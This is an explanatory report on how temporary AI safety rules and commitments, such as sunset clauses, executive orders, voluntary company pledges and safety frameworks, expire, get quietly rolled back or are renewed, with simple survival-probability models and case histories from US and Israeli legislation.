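# How temporary AI safety rules and commitments erode, expire or get renewed

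## What makes a safety obligation temporary

An AI safety obligation is a duty to address the risks of an AI system, such as by testing a model before release, reporting an accident or holding back a product that fails a test. Governments impose some of these duties, and companies take on others voluntarily. Many are temporary. Some laws have an end date, and some companies have paused work for a few weeks or promised to behave in a certain way until regulation arrives. Companies can also rewrite most of the safety policies they publish.

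Making an AI rule temporary can be reasonable, because lawmakers cannot know what the technology will be able to do three years later, and a rule that suits today's models may be pointless or harmful for their successors. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) lists AI with genetics and bioethics among the fields where science moves too fast for a legislature to settle the law with confidence. But any mechanism that lets bad rules lapse can also end good ones, often without anyone having to argue for their removal.

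What makes an obligation persist after the attention that produced it has faded, and when does an end date help people learn whether a rule works rather than help them drop it? Scholars have produced much more theory than data on the second question. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, observed that empirical studies of temporary laws remained scarce, even though reformers see such laws as a key tool of "experimentalist governance", the practice of trying a rule, measuring its effects and adjusting it.

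### Statutes, orders, promises and policies

A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, stays in force by default until a later statute repeals it. A sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless the legislature extends it. Molloy and colleagues trace sunset clauses in English statutes to 1500 or earlier. West Virginia University's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes specific sunset provisions, which sit inside a single statute, from general sunset laws. Under a general sunset law in Australia, regulations and similar instruments have, since 2003, expired after ten years unless the government exempts them or defers the date.

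Sunset clauses also differ in what has to happen before the end date. The simplest form, which Frazier calls an unqualified sunset in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, ends the law on that date. Other clauses require an evaluation first, after which legislators vote on whether to extend the law, unchanged or amended. A review clause also requires an evaluation by a set date, but the rule stays in force even if the review never happens. Reviews on their own have a mixed record. Frazier reports that nine US federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few, while a later study of 22 agencies found that they changed the text 90 percent of the time.

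An executive order is a written directive from the US president that can have the force of law if it rests on a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes such orders as impermanent because the president who signed one, or any successor, can generally revoke it. Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama each reversed a predecessor's policy on workplace union notices within weeks of taking office. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI safety, from October 2023, on 20 January 2025. The order is item 59 of 78 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That document's statement of purpose contains complaints about diversity programmes, borders and climate policy but nothing about AI.

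A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law compels it to make or keep. In July 2023 OpenAI and other leading developers made several through the White House, including ones on outside testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated media. The preamble to the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) describes them as "only a first step" toward binding rules. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The six companies already followed several of its practices, according to Deutscher (2026), *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Promising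 to continue a practice adds something only if the company keeps the promise after its own reasons for the practice are gone.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable AI models. One example is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic (2023), which had reached its eighth version by May 2026. Such policies typically rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or other action. From March 2025, Anthropic treated the ability to do all the work of a junior AI researcher as one such threshold. If tests show that a new model falls short of it, the existing safeguards are enough. If the model crosses it, the company must do more, including writing a case that identifies the main risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals and explains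 what the company has done about them. The company itself runs the tests that determine whether this duty applies. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if rivals do not maintain similar ones.

A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity. It can rest on a law or on a company's own decision.

### Five ways an obligation stops binding

The simplest way for a safety obligation to end is for its expiry date to pass without renewal. To repeal a rule, legislators have to propose the repeal, defend it and vote for it on the record, whereas a rule can lapse without a vote. An outsider may be unable to tell whether it lapsed because legislators agreed it had done its job, because they had no time to consider renewal, or because a minority kept renewal off the agenda.

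A moratorium or commitment can also end on a stated event or finding, called an exit condition, instead of a date. For example, in the 2023 commitments, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces, the companies intended their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This condition seems sound because the promises end only when law replaces them, but the text doesn't specify who decides whether a new regulation covers "substantially the same issues", and the regulation could be weaker than the promises.

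Pauses raise the same difficulty. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported in November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until then, Anthropic itself decides whether its safeguards have caught up.

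A safety obligation can be temporary because its author can revise it, and companies have the most freedom to do this. A company that wrote its own safety framework can raise a threshold, extend a deadline or delete a requirement. A president can change an executive order in much the same way. A legislature can also change its statutes, but it must first assemble a majority in public.

Postponement delays the date on which an adopted rule first applies, so nobody has to obey it yet. In the United Kingdom, many provisions take effect only when a minister makes a commencement order, and some never do. Philip Norton, a member of the House of Lords, calls these provisions "law but not law" in a foreword to the study by Molloy and colleagues. His example is the Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of Easter but which no minister has ever brought into force.

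Delays can happen in good faith. Frazier recounts that California's privacy regulator fell behind its statutory deadlines for writing rules, and a court postponed the date when those rules could apply. Frazier proposes a "sunrise clause", under which a law takes effect only after the regulator has verified that it can enforce the law. This would spare companies some arbitrary enforcement, but it would also give a law's opponents a reason to keep its regulator understaffed.

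The last route is non-performance, in which the obligation stays on paper but nobody carries it out. Some legal systems recognise desuetude, the doctrine that a statute loses its force after long disuse, but an act of the UK Parliament generally remains law until Parliament repeals it, even if nobody enforces it. Company promises are more vulnerable to non-performance, since there may be no regulator to check them. *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines*, a commentary on the 2023 commitments, criticised the agreement for providing no way to determine whether companies had kept their word. The 2026 accord does call for an independent external auditor at each company, but according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), it names no auditors and has no legal force.

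### Who can end an obligation

How easily an obligation ends depends on who can end it, what they must do to end it, and whether outsiders would see it happen.

| Kind of obligation | Who can end it | What step it takes | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | A new statute to repeal it; no step at all if a sunset clause takes effect | A repeal, yes, because the vote is public. A lapse is easier to miss. |
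| Executive order | The current president; Congress, where the order rests on power that Congress delegated | A new order, or an act of Congress | Usually, because the government publishes most orders |
| Voluntary commitment | The company that made it | None; the company can simply stop | Only if the company, its staff or an outside investigator reveals it |
| Safety framework | The company that wrote it, within any limits that law sets | Internal approval of a new version | Yes, if the company publishes the old and new texts. A change in practice alone is hard to see. |

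Federal law requires the government to print executive orders in the Federal Register, its official journal, but exempts orders that bind only federal agencies and their staff. Richards also cites a commentator's argument that a president can avoid the requirement by giving the directive another name.

Some obligations are equally easy to end, but their endings are not equally visible. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and a company can abandon a promise just as easily. The press will normally report the revocation the same day, while years may pass before anyone learns that the company abandoned its promise. Statutes are the hardest of the four to undo, unless they have a sunset clause. A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the people who want to keep it act to renew it, so on its last day it may be as easy to end as a promise.

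### Temporary restrictions and temporary permissions

Temporary bans and temporary permissions have opposite effects when they expire. If a state bans the sale of companion chatbots to children for two years and the legislature does nothing further, sales become legal when the ban ends, so delay helps the companies that want to sell. If the state instead exempts a hospital from licensing rules for two years so that it can let an AI system prescribe medicines, the prescribing has to stop when the exemption ends unless the legislature acts, so delay helps the people who think the trial unsafe.

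The difference between temporary permissions and temporary duties matters because sunset clauses owe much of their good reputation to permissions. Legislatures attached them to terrorism and Covid-19 laws that gave governments unusual powers, and Molloy and colleagues discuss them as safeguards for democracy, though often ineffective ones. When such a power lapses, the ordinary limits on the state return, whereas the lapse of an AI safety duty removes a limit on developers.

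Frazier argues for sunset clauses on restrictions. Frazier's leading example is a US rule that truckers must set out warning triangles by a stopped truck, which makes little sense when the truck has no driver. Letting such rules expire by default is a reasonable way to deal with outdated law. But the argument needs evidence about restrictions, and the history of emergency powers provides little support for it.

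A single law can be both a permission and a restriction. A Covid-19 act that let ministers close shops gave the ministers a power and restricted the shopkeepers. A law that lets inspectors into AI laboratories would likewise empower the inspectors and restrict the laboratories. The practical test is who becomes freer to act when the law expires.

### Justified revision and quiet rollback

Rules become outdated if they never change, so revising one is not in itself a sign of failure. A revision is justified when whoever made the rule announces the change and gives sound reasons for it. A quiet rollback weakens an obligation without a public decision that names and defends the change. Any of the five endings can be a quiet rollback. For example, a legislature can let a rule's expiry date pass without comment, or a company can stop running a test it promised to run.

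Organizations can make changes to their safety commitments easier to judge by keeping the original text available. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives safety goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified", each with its original wording. One goal, from February 2026, was to build an internal method of breaking the company's own safeguards that would match the outside testers it pays for the same work. The goal was due in January 2027, and Anthropic recorded it as complete in October 2026. Readers can compare that claim with the original goal, though the company still decides which modifications are meaningful enough to archive.

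Being open about a change does not show that it is justified. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed evaluations are worse. Anthropic was open about this, but it had doubled its own deadline after missing it. Only evidence that the longer interval produced better tests could show that the change was worth making.

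## How an expiry date shifts the burden of acting

A company can extend its own deadline by an internal decision, but a statute changes only when several bodies agree. A sunset clause determines whether the law's supporters or its opponents have to obtain that agreement. In the first US Congress, some members thought a tariff law did not need an end date because a later Congress could always repeal it. Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) recounts the debate and develops a general theory of temporary laws, which holds that the choice of default has large effects because it takes a legislature so much effort to act.

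### Who has to win agreement

In the United States, a bill normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose each of the three independently has a 50% chance of wanting to keep a certain law. If the law is permanent, repealing it requires all three to want it gone, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, so the law survives with probability 87.5%. If the law has an expiry date, it survives only if all three want to renew it, which has a probability of 12.5%.

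The three bodies hold the same opinions whether the law is permanent or has a sunset clause. Of the eight equally likely combinations of opinion, one has all three supporting the law and one has all three opposing it. In the other six they disagree and can pass neither a repeal nor a renewal, so a permanent law continues and a sunset law lapses. Even if each body favours the law with probability 0.9, the sunset version survives 73% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the permanent version.

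These figures depend on the bodies deciding independently, which they often don't, especially when one party controls all three. If they always agreed, both versions in the 50-50 example would survive half the time and the expiry date would make no difference. If they decided together half the time and independently otherwise, the permanent law would have a 69% chance of surviving and the sunset law 31%. An expiry date therefore matters most under divided government. The gap between the two laws' chances is wider when committees can refuse to hold a vote and when the Senate needs 60 votes to end debate, as it usually does.

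Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, recommend sunset clauses for AI statutes because they fear that inertia will keep badly designed ones in place. They write that a sunset clause "flips the burden of proof", so that a rule has to earn its renewal with evidence. But the clause directly shifts the burden of assembling agreement, not the burden of proof. Renewal needs both houses and the executive, so a rule backed by excellent evidence lapses if one house does nothing, while a useless rule continues if all three like it. Gersen gives the example of a tax credit for hiring certain workers, which Congress extended despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Guido Calabresi, a judge and legal scholar cited in Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011), objected that sunset clauses merely give the advantage of inertia to opponents of regulation.

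### Survival across several deadlines

A permanent law faces a small risk of repeal every year, while a sunset law faces a larger risk on a few known dates. If the yearly risk of repeal is q, a permanent law survives T years with probability (1−q)^T. If each renewal succeeds with probability r, a sunset law survives k renewals with probability r^k.

As an illustration, if a permanent law has a 3% chance of repeal each year, it has a 69% chance (0.97^12) of surviving 12 years. If the sunset version has four-year terms and an 80% chance of renewal each time, it has a 51% chance (0.8^3) of staying in force past year 12, because it must be renewed in years 4, 8 and 12.

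A sunset law is as likely to last as a permanent one only if its chance of renewal after each term, r, equals the permanent law's chance of getting through a term without repeal. If a term is m years and the annual risk of repeal is q, then r = (1−q)^m. With four-year terms and a 3% annual risk, r has to be about 89%. If three bodies decide independently and all must agree to renew, each must have about a 96% chance of agreeing.

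Longer terms greatly improve a temporary law's odds of survival. A study of US state sunset laws from the Mercatus Center, a research centre, found that the typical term is four to twelve years. With a twelve-year term, the law in the example needs only one renewal by year 12, so an 80% chance of renewal gives it better odds than the permanent law's 69%. With one-year terms, each renewal would need a 97% chance of success to match the permanent law.

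The formulas ignore early repeal, which sometimes happens. Gersen notes that Congress passed a five-year bankruptcy law in 1800 and repealed it after three years. The formulas also count a law as surviving even if its supporters had to weaken it to get it renewed.

### The trade-off at enactment

The permanent version of a safety law may never pass. Frazier argues that a clear end date can make legislators and the public more willing to support a bold proposal, particularly in an emergency. Underhill and Ayres (2022) likewise suggest that sunset clauses affect both whether lawmakers reach the compromise needed to pass a law and how long the law lasts.

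Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, tried to measure this effect on bills in the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. Sponsors may add sunset clauses to bills that are already in trouble, which would make a simple comparison of bills with and without them misleading. To address this, they used the number of children each legislator had as a source of variation in the use of sunset clauses. They estimated that a sunset clause raises a bill's chance of passage by 60 percent on average, but by only about 20 percent for the bills that actually had one. Their method works only if the number of children affects a bill's passage solely through the choice of a sunset clause, which is hard to verify.

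To compare the two versions fairly, supporters should multiply each version's chance of passing by its chance of surviving. The table does this for several illustrative cases. In each, the permanent law has a 3% chance of being repealed each year, and the sunset law has four-year terms.

| Illustrative case | Chance of passage | Chance of survival past year 12, if passed | Chance of a rule in force after year 12 |
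|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent law | 30% | 69% | 21% |
| Sunset law, 80% renewal | 60% | 51% | 31% |
| Sunset law, 80% renewal, smaller gain at passage | 50% | 51% | 26% |
| Sunset law, 80% renewal, slight gain at passage | 36% | 51% | 18% |
| Sunset law, 70% renewal | 60% | 34% | 21% |

If the end date raises the chance of passage from 30% to 60%, the sunset version is more likely to leave a rule in force after year 12. Fagan and Bilgel's more modest estimate makes that result less certain. A gain of 20 percentage points would raise the chance of passage to 50% and keep the sunset version ahead, but a proportional gain of a fifth would raise it only to 36%, leaving the permanent version ahead.

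The answer also depends on how long the rule needs to last. With a 60% chance of passage and an 80% chance of each renewal, the sunset version stays ahead through its sixth renewal, in year 24, and falls slightly behind at its seventh. Supporters who care mainly about the next decade therefore have more reason to accept an end date than those who want a lasting institution.

### Why renewals are not independent

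The formula r^k assumes that every renewal has the same chance of passing, regardless of earlier renewals. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) gives reason to doubt this by tracing a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem, grew in scope and size, and became exceedingly difficult to repeal. If early renewals make later ones easier, with chances of 80%, 90% and then 95%, the sunset law has a 68% chance of lasting past year 12, almost the same as the permanent law.

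A safety duty has fewer natural defenders than a subsidy, whose recipients will fight to keep it. The duty may still have some, such as auditors hired to check compliance and companies that have already paid to comply and don't want rivals to undercut them.

The formula also underestimates average survival when laws differ in their chances of renewal. Suppose half of all sunset laws have a 95% chance at each renewal and the other half have 65%. The average chance at the first deadline is 80%, which the formula would turn into 51% surviving three renewals. The actual share is 57%, because laws with the lower chance tend to expire early, which raises the average chance among those that remain.

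Sceptics who vote for a law because it has an end date may later refuse to renew it. If their refusal lowers the chance of renewal from 80% to 70%, the sunset version loses its whole advantage in the example above. The sceptics can also lose. Frazier warns that sponsors may win opponents over by promising a faithful review, only for the politics to change, the review to omit critical information and the temporary law to become permanent.

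The risk of repeal varies from year to year, since a change of government can threaten many laws at once. Gersen argues that temporary laws are especially risky for the legislators who pass them when majorities are unstable, because the legislators in office at the deadline will have to decide again and may want something quite different.

### The cost of passing a law twice

Gersen divides the political effort behind a law into enactment costs, which legislators bear when they pass it, and maintenance costs, which come from later efforts to repeal, amend or defend it. Gersen argues that temporary laws don't take more effort overall, even though legislators have to pass them more than once. A temporary law usually meets less resistance at the start. Its opponents also have little reason to campaign for repeal in the second year of a three-year law, when they can block renewal a year later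 with less effort.

Suppose a permanent law takes 100 units of effort to pass and 5 a year to defend over four years, while a temporary one takes 60 to pass, none to defend and 60 to renew. Each takes 120 in total. With other numbers, either could take less, and Gersen concludes that neither kind inherently requires more effort. But a temporary law leaves much of the work to whoever holds office when it is due to expire.

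Kysar also finds the total hard to predict but objects to leaving the work to later legislators, because renewing old laws takes up their time. A study that both scholars cite found that expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of 56 percent of congressional committee chairs. Kysar imagines a Congress that plans to renew a law in the autumn but has to spend those months responding to a terrorist attack. The law could lapse even though a majority wanted to keep it.

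Adler and Walker (2023) want Congress to go back to regularly reauthorizing the statutes that give federal agencies their powers, using sunset clauses where necessary, because broad grants of authority weaken democratic control. But they accept that in some fields the drawbacks may outweigh the benefits. Kysar concedes that permanent laws also burden later legislatures, which have to spend effort to repeal them.

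Uncertainty about renewal also makes it harder for the people a law affects to plan. Kysar points to General Electric's 2007 annual report, in which the company warned investors that a favourable tax provision might expire, although Congress had extended it all four previous times. A pension scheme such as Social Security would make little sense with a ten-year end date, because nobody could rely on it for retirement. But a known date tells people when the law might change, which can help them prepare.

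### Whether a deadline brings better information

Gersen's main policy argument for temporary laws is that legislators know more when a law is due to expire than they did when they passed it. A second decision lets them correct a first one that was probably wrong, but if the first was probably right, the second adds little and gives opponents a chance to end a good law. The benefit therefore depends on how uncertain legislators were at the start, so Gersen favours a presumption that laws on newly recognised risks should be temporary.

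People tend to overestimate dangers that are vivid or recent, so legislators may face pressure to pass excessive laws after a disaster. Gersen argues that politicians often can't resist this pressure, but that an end date at least lets them reconsider after the alarm has faded.

Kysar responds that people also underreact to risks. They discount evidence that conflicts with their beliefs, tolerate dangers they already live with, and care more about a loss today than an equal loss later. Lawmakers took decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. An expiry date can make matters worse if a rule is already too weak. Gersen partly anticipates this, noting that the public may demand too little protection before a risk materialises, and that there is little evidence on whether laws passed after disasters are systematically good or bad.

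The case for making AI safety rules temporary depends on whether legislators are more likely to overreact or underreact, and general findings about human bias don't settle that. The problem resembles Kysar's examples in some ways, since developers pay for testing now, while the harms it might prevent are uncertain and mostly in the future.

Legislatures can also revise permanent laws in response to new information. Kysar cites a US ban on travel by HIV-positive foreigners, which Congress wrote into statute in 1993 and removed in 2008 after scientists had agreed that such travel posed no health risk. A supporter of sunset clauses could fairly reply that this correction took 15 years.

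Both scholars recognise that an end date can distort the evidence legislators hope to collect. A company that expects a costly rule to lapse may do as little as possible to comply. For example, it might hire a contractor to meet a four-year testing requirement instead of building its own team. Legislators would then see disappointing results and might drop a rule that would have worked well if companies had expected it to last. Gersen concludes that temporary laws are better at producing information when the evidence comes from sources such as scientific research than when it comes from the behaviour of the people they regulate.

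Deadlines might also make lobbyists more honest. An industry that has to return to the legislature in three years has a reason not to mislead it now, since legislators can punish the deception at renewal. Kysar replies that frequent contact can instead leave legislators working for the industry. Gersen's own case study is a three-year programme that Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, under which the federal government shared insurers' losses from terrorism. Insurers presented terrorism as a new and uniquely unpredictable risk, although they had been seeking similar federal support for natural disasters since the 1980s. Congressional hearings gave this history little emphasis, and Gersen calls the episode "something of an embarrassment" for this part of the theory.

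### Deadlines as repeated chances to collect support

Recurring deadlines also give legislators repeated chances to obtain campaign contributions, votes and other benefits from interest groups. Kysar argues that legislators can collect more of these benefits when a law is about to expire, because they can easily carry out a threat to let it lapse.

Kysar quotes a member of Congress who, when asked why certain tax breaks were not permanent, answered, "I'd lose all my friends!" A lobbyist described telling clients that a permanent extension was a long shot, then getting them one more year and keeping their business. Viswanathan (2007) also finds, in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, that uncertainty over expiring tax provisions gives legislators opportunities to extract rents from lobbyists.

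Gersen replies that a temporary law is worth less to the group lobbying for it. Suppose a group gains v each year from a law and values each year at 95% of the one before. A permanent law is then worth v/(1−0.95), or 20v, while a four-year law with no prospect of renewal is worth about 3.7v. A rational group should therefore offer much less for the temporary law. The lower price might let smaller groups compete for laws they could not otherwise afford, which could make lobbying more diverse or simply more wasteful.

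The tax scholar George Yin argues that legislators can get repeated support without sunset clauses, by threatening to repeal permanent laws or by offering new ones. Kysar replies that a threat of repeal is less credible than a threat of expiry, and that few groups can afford to pay large sums. In her analysis of 2008 data, the median senator received only five donations of $5,000 or more from political action committees, which raise and donate campaign money. Because donors can give only so much at one time, legislators also have a reason to return to the same ones. This evidence makes the incentive plausible but doesn't show how much extra money the deadlines bring in.

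Most of these examples concern tax breaks, where a well-organised group wants renewal and has to persuade every body whose approval is required. With an AI safety duty, the best-organised group may be the developers who want it to lapse, and it lapses if any one of those bodies does nothing. The public benefits from the duty, but each person has a small stake and little reason to lobby. Congress's habit of renewing tax breaks is therefore weak evidence that it would renew safety duties.

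Kysar favours a general presumption against temporary laws but would relax it for emergencies and genuine experiments. In an emergency, legislators can tie the law's end date to the event, and interest groups may disband once the event is over. Kysar and Gersen disagree more sharply about new risks with no obvious end. Most AI risks are of this kind, so legislators have to choose an expiry date without an event to guide them.

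## What happened to other laws when their expiry dates arrived

In 1994 the US Congress passed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale of magazines holding more than ten rounds and many semi-automatic weapons. In March 1996 the House of Representatives voted 239 to 173 to repeal the ban, but the Senate never acted on the bill, so the ban stayed in force. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, but then rejected the whole bill. Renewal, like repeal, needed the approval of both chambers, and the House never voted on it, although President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal. The ban lapsed on 13 September.

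The criminologist Christopher Koper and colleagues assessed the ban for the Justice Department in 2004 and judged that renewing it would probably have a small effect on gun violence, perhaps too small to measure reliably. One reason was that owners could keep and resell weapons and magazines made before the ban, so millions were still in circulation ten years later. Opponents could therefore argue that the ban had achieved little, and supporters that it had not yet had time to work.

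### The Patriot Act, internet taxes and voting rights

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. The Justice Department and the FBI, which used these powers, pressed for renewal. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent in March 2006.

Congress set new dates for the other two, which covered court orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. It did the same for a related 2004 power to monitor foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group. Between December 2009 and November 2019 it extended these three powers six times, and only the extension of June 2015 changed them much. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed that the government was using the business-records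 power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress let the powers lapse briefly in 2015, then renewed them with a ban on bulk collection.

The three powers lapsed again in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal bill, and House leaders gave up in May after President Trump threatened a veto. Investigators could still use the old powers in cases they had opened before the lapse.

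The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 began as a three-year moratorium on new state and local taxes on internet access. It lapsed for five weeks in 2001 and for 13 months from November 2003, but Congress restored it each time and made it permanent in February 2016. The original act also set up a commission to study how governments should tax online commerce. The commission could not reach the two-thirds majority needed for formal recommendations on the main questions, but Congress kept extending the moratorium anyway.

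The preclearance rule in the Voting Rights Act of 1965 is a closer parallel to an AI safety duty. It required certain states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Congress first passed it for five years and renewed it in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006, the last time by 390 votes to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. Civil rights organisations campaigned for it at each renewal, and it outlasted its first deadline by decades.

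Before the 2006 vote, Congress gathered more than 15,000 pages of evidence on whether discrimination continued. But it kept a formula based on data from the 1960s and early 1970s to decide which places needed approval. The Supreme Court struck down that formula in 2013 because it was out of date, and the approval requirement has been largely inactive since.

### Two laws that lapsed in 2025 and 2026

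The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a separate court order for each target. Both laws lapsed despite having influential supporters.

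| Date | Law | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | CISA 2015 | The original ten-year term ended, and the law lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 | CISA 2015 | A stopgap funding law restored it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | CISA 2015 | It lapsed again, for a few days |
| 3 February 2026 | CISA 2015 | Congress restored it until 30 September |
| April 2026 | Section 702 | The two-year term was due to end on 20 April; Congress extended it, apparently in two steps, to 12 June |
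| 12 June 2026 | Section 702 | The law lapsed, but surveillance continued under an existing court approval |
| September 2026 | CISA 2015 | Another stopgap extended it to 11 December |

At the start of December 2026, CISA 2015 was days from expiring. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) notes that a federal report on AI and cybersecurity included experts' calls for a long-term renewal but did not mention either lapse.

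Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes bipartisan support for the law in both chambers and a unanimous House committee vote to extend it to 2035. The obstacle to renewal is Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee and wants any long-term renewal to include a provision that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, says Paul has blocked every long-term extension.

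A coalition of 35 industry groups was pressing Congress in November to renew the cyber threat information-sharing law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They wanted a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

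The lapses seem to have done modest damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, but the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Daniel also wants Congress to update the law for AI, for example by covering distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model to copy its abilities. The dispute over renewal has taken attention away from such an update.

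Congress failed to renew Section 702 amid a wider range of disputes. A procedural vote in the Senate failed in early June, with seven Republicans joining Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House then rejected a short-term extension on 11 June (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Some opponents wanted the FBI to need a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also describes a dispute over who should serve as acting intelligence chief. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026), a hostile account of the programme, blames Trump for tying renewal to a voting bill that could not pass.

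The surveillance continued after 12 June because the law's transition rules keep existing court approvals in force until they expire. A special court approves the government's procedures each year, and it reportedly did so in March. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still comply with orders issued under such an approval. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to a Brennan Center for Justice calculation cited in the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

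The two sides now disagree about which Congress should decide. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that intelligence officials asked in November for prompt renewal, and that some senior Democrats and Republicans hoped to add it to the defence bill. Privacy groups want to wait for the new Congress in January, where they expect more support for a warrant rule. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026), a coalition of these groups asks leaders to keep the programme out of any bill that Congress has to pass. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include renewal in the defence bill.

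### Studies of many laws at once

Laws that attract a public fight are unusual, so individual cases can mislead. The broadest count, by Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) in *שעתן היפה של הוראות־השעה?*, covers every law that Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed between February 1949 and June 2018. They classed a law as temporary if its title contained the Hebrew label for a temporary provision. This misses a few temporary laws without the label, such as a 1999 ban on human cloning, but it avoids subjective judgements about each text.

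Israel's Knesset passed 23 temporary laws in its first decade and 172 in its most recent one, which the study covered only in part. Their share of all laws rose from 3.9% to 12.8%, so the increase was not just a result of the Knesset passing more laws overall. In an earlier version of the research, Bar-Siman-Tov found that most of the temporary laws had expired, contrary to a common belief that such laws nearly always become permanent.

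Many of the Israeli laws dealt with a single event or filled a gap until a fuller law was ready, so everyone may have expected them to expire. Their expiry therefore doesn't show that most contested safety rules would lapse. Other laws labelled temporary lasted far longer than the label suggested. In 2003, the Knesset passed a "temporary" law restricting family reunification with Palestinians from the occupied territories. It kept extending the law until July 2021, when a tied vote let it lapse, and passed a new version eight months later.

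Israeli governments also use end dates to get bills passed. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) found that government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills in general. It describes cases in which the temporary label helped ministers overcome objections and avoid scrutiny by parliament, the press and the courts. The higher rate could also partly reflect which bills governments choose to make temporary.

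Permanent laws are less secure than people tend to think. The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied the 2,059 domestic programmes that the US government set up between 1971 and 2003, and found high rates of cuts, alterations and terminations, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. These were more common after control of Congress changed parties. For instance, terminations rose sharply in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency.

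Eric Patashnik, another political scientist, summarised the result in an interview with the Niskanen Center, saying that a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. That comes to between 34 and 40 percent over the decade. The figure includes restructured programmes, so the chance of a programme ending outright is lower. These are also mainly spending programmes, and a duty on companies has different supporters and opponents.

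US states ran the largest experiment with expiry dates. In 1976 Colorado adopted the first general sunset law for state agencies, which closed an agency on a set date unless legislators voted to continue it. About three dozen states had followed by the early 1980s. In a 1982 survey of nearly 1,500 agency reviews, Common Cause, the citizens' group that had promoted sunset laws, found that legislators had terminated roughly one agency in five, modified nearly a third and continued the rest with little or no change.

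Within about 15 years of Colorado's sunset law, roughly a dozen states had repealed or suspended their own. The reviews took legislators and staff a lot of time, and many of the agencies closed as a result were small licensing boards that cost little to run. So legislators found the reviews hard to justify as a way to save money, even if they improved the agencies that survived.

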